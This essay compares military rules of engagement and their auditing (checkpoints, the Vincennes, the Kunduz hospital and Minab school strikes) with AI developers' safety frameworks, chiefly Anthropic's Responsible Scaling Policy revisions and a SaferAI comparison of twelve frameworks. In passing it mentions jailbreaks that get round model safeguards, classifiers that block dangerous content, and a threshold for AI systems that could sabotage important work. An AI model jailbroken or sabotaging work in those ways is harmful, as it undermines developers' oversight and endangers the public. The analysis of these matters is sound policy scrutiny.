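Soldiers at a checkpoint face the same problem with cars. Armies usually teach them graduated force, or escalation of force, which means starting with the mildest measure that might work. Signs and barriers up the road slow drivers. If a car keeps coming, soldiers may shout and signal, show their weapons, fire warning shots where the rules allow them, shoot at the car and finally at the driver.

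Forces do not always have to go through every step. Under the American standing rules, they should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, but may respond at once to an attack. Time is often very short. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in six seconds, so moving the first barrier further away may help more than rewording the card.

The steps also work only if the other person notices and understands them. The pilot of Flight 655 was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Fogarty wanted ships to include the aircraft's transponder code in their warnings, because a pilot would recognise it as his own. The local command had already revised the wording, and Crist thought the new version was adequate.

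A good checkpoint exercise would therefore include drivers who are confused, frightened or unable to brake, along with a bomber who behaves normally until the last moment. Afterwards, instructors could ask the soldiers what they had seen and what they had assumed, since the crew of the Vincennes might not have shot down the airliner if they had made that distinction.

### Vague triggers and precise ones

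A vague trigger such as hostile intent leaves the decision to the person on the spot, who has the latest information but may also be tired, frightened or mistaken. A precise trigger is easier to apply and to check afterwards, but its author has to foresee the cases it will cover. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume aircraft flying to or from Iran over the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to 14,000 feet, so under this rule alone they would not have presumed it harmless. Fogarty also wanted airliners to reach the higher altitude over land before crossing the Gulf.

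Precise rules seem most useful for steps that are easy to take and reverse. A rule requiring a radio call to any military aircraft within 45 miles would have left Moncrief no decision to make at 21:03, though it would also have led to some unnecessary calls. It is much harder to write a numerical rule for when to fire.

Drafters of safety frameworks face a similar choice. If a capability threshold refers to "meaningful" help with a weapon, the company's staff have to decide what that means, and they may disagree, as people have over the wording of OpenAI's rule on internal use. If the threshold is a test score, anyone can check it, but a model may be dangerous in a way the test does not measure. Developers could use fixed scores to trigger minor steps, such as further testing or a report to a superior, and leave more room for judgement about release.

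AI developers' staff would still need practice with ambiguous results, including false alarms and dangerous models that look safe. They usually have days to decide, while Rogers had minutes, so they have much less excuse for not checking the data themselves.

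## Auditing rules of engagement after the Kunduz and Minab strikes

After the attacks involving the Stark and the Vincennes, American officers investigated other American officers, and their superiors decided what to do about the findings. The US armed forces still check compliance with rules of engagement in much the same way. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and within seven months the military had released a long report and disciplined 16 people. In February 2026 US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and nearly nine months later the military had not released any findings.

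### From a first report to a court-martial

Checks often begin when troops report a suspected violation to their superiors. The commander then makes or delegates a short inquiry to find out roughly what happened and whether to investigate further.

If it does, a commander appoints an officer to conduct a formal administrative investigation. In the Army, regulation AR 15-6 sets the procedure. The investigating officer interviews witnesses, collects documents and recommends what to do. The commander who ordered the investigation may approve, change or reject the findings. Higher headquarters often see the report, but the public sees it only if the military releases it, normally without names or classified passages.

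An administrative investigation can lead to a reprimand, retraining or removal from command, but only a court-martial can impose a prison sentence. Just Security explains that rules of engagement have the force of a lawful order, so disobeying them is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US forces. Article 92 also covers neglect of duty, so a prosecutor does not always have to prove that a soldier meant to break a rule.

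A civilian-harm assessment establishes whether an operation probably killed or injured civilians, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, to learn from past cases and to give the public a way to report harm (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). These assessments can catch problems that a disciplinary investigation might miss, such as a rule that everyone obeys but that leads to more civilian deaths than its drafters expected.

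### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, ran a trauma centre in Kunduz. US special forces were supporting Afghan troops in the city, with air support from an AC-130 gunship, an aircraft with guns along one side. The gunship's crew meant to attack an insurgent-controlled building but instead attacked the trauma centre, about 400 metres away.

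General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the main errors to reporters that November. The crew took off early to answer an emergency call and missed their usual briefing. Equipment then failed, so they could not send video or electronic messages. They believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved further away, where their targeting system was less accurate. The target's coordinates then led them to an open field. They looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and found the hospital. When they came closer, the coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description and went back to the hospital.

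According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF had given the hospital's correct coordinates to several US officials, and the military had correctly entered the hospital in its "No Strike List" database. But the crew did not have ready access to the database during the strike, and the hospital had no red cross or similar symbol that they could easily see at night.

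The crew opened fire at about 2:08 in the morning. At about 2:19, MSF staff began telling US officials that the hospital was under attack. The message went through several levels of command, and the special forces commander on the ground stopped the attack at about 2:38. Investigators judged the response during those 19 minutes inadequate.

They counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF later raised the death toll to 42, including 14 of its own staff. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the region, relied mainly on MSF for its figures and had not verified them independently.

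### Who judged the Kunduz strike

Campbell ordered the investigation himself. He brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to lead it, with more than a dozen specialists to help them. They visited the hospital, interviewed over 65 people and collected more than 3,000 pages of evidence, much of it classified. Campbell approved the result on 21 November and announced the key findings four days later. Central Command put a redacted version online in April 2016.

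Campbell concluded that some of the people involved had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The Greenfield Recorder (2016) quotes the investigators as calling the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist". That suggests at least two failures, since nobody at the hospital posed a threat and the crew used far more force than even the supposed threat justified. The Hill adds that the hospital had treated some insurgents, but that the investigation found it was not a base for their operations.

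The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might deserve discipline. According to CENTCOM (2016), Campbell handled the cases of 12 who were in Afghanistan. General Joseph Votel, then head of Special Operations Command, considered the cases of five who had returned to the United States, including one whom Campbell had already removed from command. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer was suspended from command, seven people were reprimanded, six were sent to counselling and two were sent to retraining courses. A reprimand can end an officer's hopes of promotion, but nobody faced a court-martial.

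The commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed to them. Central Command also said that people usually reserve the term "war crimes" for intentional acts. That helps explain why it did not call the strike a war crime, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody was criminally charged, because military law can also punish careless killing. Specialist Mowris, for example, was court-martialed for negligent homicide in Somalia. There is a reasonable case for leniency, since people who expect prosecution for honest mistakes may be less willing to tell investigators what happened. But senior officers of the same armed forces made the decision, and one of them, Votel, had since moved to Central Command and so also presented the report to the public.

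Doctors Without Borders (MSF) called the attack a war crime and demanded an international investigation, WGBH (2016) reported. It did not trust a party to the conflict to investigate itself, so it appealed to a fact-finding commission under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol. The commission needed the consent of the governments involved and never got it. *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016) reports that the Defense Department rebuffed the calls for an independent inquiry. MSF says in its own statement that it received a two-hour oral briefing the day before the Pentagon's report was released, but could not read the report until it was public.

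Campbell's investigators had access to classified files and to witnesses at every level of command, which an outside commission might have struggled to get. As a result of their work, over 9,000 personnel received extra training on the rules by the end of November 2015, and crews now had the No Strike List loaded on their aircraft before take-off. But MSF could not check whether the investigators had asked the right questions about the commanders above the crew.

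### Minab, 28 February 2026

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school came on the first morning of the US and Israeli war on Iran, while children were in class. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the reporting of larger outlets, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, and Central Command had taken the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the building as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

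The school had once been part of the compound, but a wall had separated them for about ten years. Amnesty International (2026) published satellite imagery from December 2025 showing the wall and people standing in front of the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", though he said that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery.

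After Kunduz, where the crew could not see a correct database, the main reform was to load the no-strike list onto aircraft. That would probably not have prevented the Minab strike, because it helps only if the list is right, and the Minab planners used a database entry that was years out of date.

Most of the dead were children, but reported totals differ. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168. Among early American reports, WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gave 165 and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two US strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. The remaining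 156 match the prosecutor's figure for Minab, though the mission may have used his count. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

#### The unpublished investigation

Hegseth announced an investigation in March. Pentagon officials said they had assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom they did not name. According to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In July lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, though it had been almost finished for months. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released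 it by 26 November.

The delay makes it hard to establish the cause. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to be the result of new technology. They mentioned Claude, Anthropic's language model, which worked with the military's Maven software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. By October, Bloomberg was reporting that investigators, in their unpublished findings, blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. Both accounts could be partly true, since people may trust software too much when it repeats an old mistake. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators changed their minds or different officials emphasised different things.

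The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have done its own detailed review of the strike, but CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered one. The agency had reason to be cautious about starting one unasked. It had earlier reviewed US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without an express request, and its findings undermined President Trump's account of their success. Its director later lost his job. In reviewing this strike, the agency would also have been partly auditing its own database.

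The most detailed public judgement therefore came from outside, from a UN mission. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission concluded US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. After Kunduz, Central Command had used a narrower definition of a war crime, which usually requires intent. Under the UN mission's approach, failing to check a target can be a war crime if the people responsible knew the danger. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the State Department dismissed it, saying the United States had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission.

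### The case for looser rules

Two days after the Minab strike, Hegseth told reporters there would be "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war, repeating his phrase from the previous September. On 13 March he promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Taken literally, giving no quarter means killing people who surrender, which the law of armed conflict forbids. Lawmakers asked whether he was calling for war crimes.

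His policy has more serious arguments behind it than those remarks suggest. The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* (2026) reports that early in his tenure he signed a directive easing limits on airstrikes and special forces operations. During the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, General Alex Grynkewich said that commanders could strike a broader set of targets and that the President had given them more authority, which let them react faster. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought it good "to constrain the warfighter as little as possible". According to an article on Newswav, critics of the civilian-harm programme argue that planners already applied the law of war, so further reviews only slowed them down.

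The argument about speed is strongest for targets that move, such as a missile launcher that will be gone in ten minutes. It is much weaker for a building, which planners can usually check in advance.

Defenders of Hegseth also point out that the Kunduz strike happened under President Obama, who had not loosened the rules in this way. This is a fair reply to the claim that strict rules would have saved the school. Nothing reported about Minab suggests that any rule permitted an attack on a school, and the immediate problem seems to have been bad information. Looser rules could still have contributed if they led planners to strike more targets with less time to check each one, but the evidence so far does not establish this.

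Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, took a different tone from Hegseth in a memo to his forces dated 26 May and reported in June. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* quotes him as writing that the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality". He told troops to distinguish civilians from fighters in every strike. His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. It may have mattered to officers who were unsure which of their superiors to believe, but it described existing duties and did not add staff to check targets or investigate complaints.

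### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon had been building that capacity since 2022, when it adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan included dedicated staff, a shared database of incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress also required. The inspector general found that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. Progress was already slow because the department struggled to hire qualified people and the steering committee gave poor guidance.

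That month, the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision, but much of the work had stopped. The Army had ended funding for the database, the steering committee had not met since December 2024, and the centre had lost many of its staff and leaders. One regional or functional command had largely got rid of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the September deadline.

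NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm office by about 90 per cent. Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* notes, citing NPR, that Central Command had one person working on reducing civilian casualties when the war on Iran began. Human Rights Watch (2026) says Hegseth also replaced the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that studied the civilian surroundings of military operations.

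These cuts affect investigations as well as targeting. The Intercept reported that on the day the inspector general's evaluation came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The defunded database could have helped corroborate them.

It is uncertain whether better staffing would have saved the school. Experienced people also make mistakes, and investigators have not published an account of who could have caught this one. But one person with recent imagery and the authority to change the database entry could have corrected it, and the Pentagon had reduced the number of people whose job was to look for such errors.

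### An armed force as its own auditor

Congress had tried to protect this work by requiring both the centre and a civilian-casualty policy in law. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre, and it let the centre shrink without waiting for repeal. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader "You are in violation of the law", as quoted in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, but the statute gave him no quick way to restore the staff.

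The inspector general recommended a plan to make sure the department obeyed the law. The head of policy disagreed that it needed one, so the recommendation remained unresolved. An inspector general can keep asking but cannot order the department to act. The office also depends on political leaders. Just Security points out that the Trump administration had abruptly dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, and that the choice of his successor raised doubts about the office's independence.

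Presidents can remove the penalty too. In 2019 Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, an Army officer serving a 19-year sentence for ordering a soldier to fire on unarmed Afghans, and Matt Golsteyn, whom the Army had charged with murder. Hegseth, then a television host, had lobbied for the pardons.

Some of this power is hard to avoid, because elected leaders should control the armed forces and military investigators will often have better access to evidence than anyone else. But the same leaders can loosen the rules, cut the staff who look for violations and decide when the public may read the findings. Senior officers chose to publish most of the story after Kunduz, while the Pentagon had much the same discretion after Minab and published nothing.

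Executives at an AI company similarly control their safety staff's budget and which test results to release. The public evidence about Minab came largely from satellite images and footage of the missile. If a company broke its own rules while using a model internally, outsiders would probably have nothing comparable to examine.

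## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its central promise was that Anthropic would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the safeguards were ready. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. It now has plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

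### The promise and the safety levels

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that passed a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say which safeguards models several generations away would need.

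Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This was in effect a promise to pause if the company could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic later said it had made the promise "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

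Anthropic's 2023 promise relied partly on future government action. In the post explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) recalled that some of the later safeguards had always looked difficult or impossible for one company to implement. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate by the time models were capable enough to need those safeguards.

### Nine versions

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table draws on the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the current version.

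| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a broader case for safety; adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of thieves that level 3 security must stop |
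| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; drops the unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; says Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold again; limits who must see unredacted risk reports |

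Version 2.0 kept the promise but changed how Anthropic would decide whether it applied. Staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. They had to do a full assessment every six months instead of every three. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety buffer meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold. It had sensible reasons, since fixed tests can miss new dangers and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But outsiders now had less to check, because more of the decision depended on staff judgement.

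Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. The company said that capability thresholds did not fall neatly into levels.

### Four breaches in the first year

With version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the original policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without amending the policy, which it considered ambiguous on this point. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what it could do. In one subject area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

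Anthropic judged that all four problems posed minimal risk. It began tracking the missing techniques and dealt with the other three problems at least partly by changing the policy. It doubled the testing interval, cleared up the ambiguity and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement. After the Kunduz strike, by contrast, the US armed forces retrained people and changed their equipment, but kept the rule against attacking hospitals.

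A three-day delay hardly matters, and a rushed test may well be worse than a late one. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing breaches that outsiders would probably never have found. But if a company responds to a missed requirement by loosening it, its compliance record can improve without anyone becoming more careful.

### The third level in May 2025

The if-then commitment had its main practical effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards for some of its models as a precaution, although it could not say definitively that the models had crossed a threshold. The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it built better classifiers because of the policy, and that the burden was reasonable.

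In the same month, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for this level by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month when it first had to meet it, which invites suspicion.

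### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like", and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It could not persuade governments or rivals to act with evidence like this.

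The other reason was that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made levels 4 and 5 easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

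The ambiguity argument seems weaker than the argument about rivals. Unclear thresholds are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, or to act early as Anthropic did in 2025, but they do not justify letting a company continue once it knows it has crossed one. The argument about rivals does justify that, if it is correct.

Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying the policy out, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic says its governance rules are similar to the previous ones, so the February rewrite was presumably proposed and approved in the same way. The company announced the rewrite on its website the day it took effect. The policy does not require earlier notice, so outsiders had no chance to object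 to the final text before it applied.

### How version 3.4 works

The policy centers on a table of four capability thresholds. Two concern biological and chemical weapons, one AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one the automation of research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

The gap between the two lists is largest for the most dangerous models. One threshold covers a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as level 3 to more kinds of use, and to share information about the threat with policymakers. It recommends something much stricter for the industry, which is that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or misuse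 stolen weights.

This threshold also shows how hard it is to tell whether a revision has loosened a rule. In version 3.0, a model met it by giving "significant" help towards weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model has to substitute for scarce experts, which sounds stricter, but the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19.

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It publicly grades itself on them and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it is failing to meet them. The goals can still have some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it planned to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It finished the system in October 2026, nearly three months early.

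Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. It must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model is much riskier than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude of one of the company's risk assessments.

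The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether development may continue. The board and the trust normally see the decision afterwards. This gives the same two people the power to judge the evidence, interpret the rule and propose a new one.

### The appendix on competitors

An appendix contains what remains of the old promise. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and requires Anthropic to delay in two situations.

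If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will also delay until its own are at least as good. The appendix also requires Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match any single rival's better safeguard if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival, but this does not necessarily require a delay.

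Like the self-defence exception in military rules, the appendix responds to the worry that a strict rule could leave those who obey it at the mercy of those who do not. But self-defence suspends the ordinary limits only while there is a threat, and only against the people responsible. Anthropic is free to continue by default and restricts itself only if it learns enough about its rivals. It admits that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether a situation applies. When it is unsure, it therefore tends to be free to go ahead, whereas a soldier with the Iraq card who was unsure of a target had to ask a superior.

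The risks also fall on different people. A soldier who fires in self-defence mainly endangers the attacker. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model because a rival has, it adds to the risk for everyone. Anthropic could reply that a careless rival in the lead would also be worse for everyone. That argument is less like self-defence and more like the defence of foreign civilians, which US troops may undertake only with approval from the highest level.

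Anthropic has a weaker version of this safeguard. If a decision to continue relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. Both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance, but they are at least a step removed from the people who want to train the model.

### The research threshold and the delay of November 2026

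A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two years' worth of progress would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

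Small differences in measurement matter here. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that the leading signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR put the figure implied by the unpublished version at 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking they had not.

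On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It maintained that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold on its own. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under the old promise, Anthropic would have needed adequate safeguards before it trained or released a model with catastrophic potential. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, closer study of Claude's behaviour and reports on all of this, but does not require it to stop. The appendix probably doesn't require a delay either, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US frontier companies are rarely more than a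 few months apart.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

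Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and moved on to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose such a public deception. Anthropic has not published enough to settle the question, but faking the delay would put its staff's trust at considerable risk.

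### Was it a broken promise?

Some critics call the February rewrite a broken promise and say that Anthropic's staff had described the old policy as binding. The phrase "public commitment" supports their view. In Anthropic's defence, it had always intended the policy to be a "living document", and it announced the change openly when it could have left the promise in place and quietly weakened the definitions. But people who relied on the promise could reasonably have expected revisions only to its details, not to the duty to stop.

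Some critics think slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to build self-improving AI to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei's proposals are like slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Anthropic's old policy would at least have required the company to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model.

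Whether it would help for Anthropic to pause alone depends largely on how much safer it is than its rivals. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposed for illustration that fast development had about an 80 per cent chance of going well with Anthropic in the race, and perhaps 60 per cent if only others were racing. On those numbers, pausing alone would make a good outcome less likely. If the gap were much smaller, the case for staying in the race would depend on other things, such as how much Anthropic's presence speeds everyone up.

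Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that staying at the front lets Anthropic start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy, which is some evidence for this. But if rivals copy Anthropic's restraint, they may also copy its decision to make restraint conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, and considers the safety standard at the "top" woefully inadequate.

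In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China. This demands much more than the old policy did, but it also supports part of Anthropic's argument, because no company can negotiate such a deal. Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

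The November delay weakens the claim that one company can achieve little by stopping. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and Anthropic evidently thought the time would make its next model safer. The old promise could have required a much longer, possibly indefinite stop, and it is reasonable to fear that more. But Anthropic could have replaced that promise with one of limited delays. Instead, it decides each time whether to slow down and for how long.

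### The seven questions

1. Who issues the rule, and can the bound party rewrite it? Anthropic's board does, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust has to be consulted but has no veto over changes to the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

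2. Is the trigger stated in advance, so that an outsider can check it? Anthropic publishes its thresholds, but applying them takes judgement and often confidential data. It may also notice too late. In its prospectus it admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

3. What holds when the rule is silent? Development continues unless the company decides otherwise. The research threshold in principle covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

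4. Who grants exceptions, and is the request recorded? Anthropic may depart from the safeguards it has described in a risk report if it tracks noteworthy departures and reports them, generally in a later one. That leaves a record, but the policy requires no written request beforehand of the kind a ship's captain sends to headquarters.

5. Are people trained on it? The policy requires no rehearsals. All full-time employees receive the roadmap, and at least 200 receive the unredacted risk reports, so many people should know what the company has promised. Knowing it is different from having practised what to do when a test result looks wrong.

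6. Who inspects? Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the policy protects them from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on their reports. About once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good ones. Outside experts must also review some risk reports.

7. What is the penalty? Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it confirms a breach, without saying what that might be. It must tell its board about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional. The policy itself is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents.

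## What twelve companies' safety frameworks commit them to

Anthropic's policy leaves a lot to the company's own judgement, but most other developers have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They published the study in December 2025, and the figures below come from a later revision. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

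### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The study covers the companies that had promised, at or after the Seoul summit, to publish a framework and had done so. Six others, including Mistral AI, had made the promise but not published one.

The researchers drew up 65 criteria in four dimensions, which count equally towards the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Within each dimension, criteria the researchers thought more important carry more weight.

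Each framework got one of seven marks, from 0 to 100 per cent, on each criterion. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". Under one criterion, for example, a company should describe the worst outcome it is prepared to risk in each area. Meta got 75 per cent for listing specific catastrophes it meant to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results.

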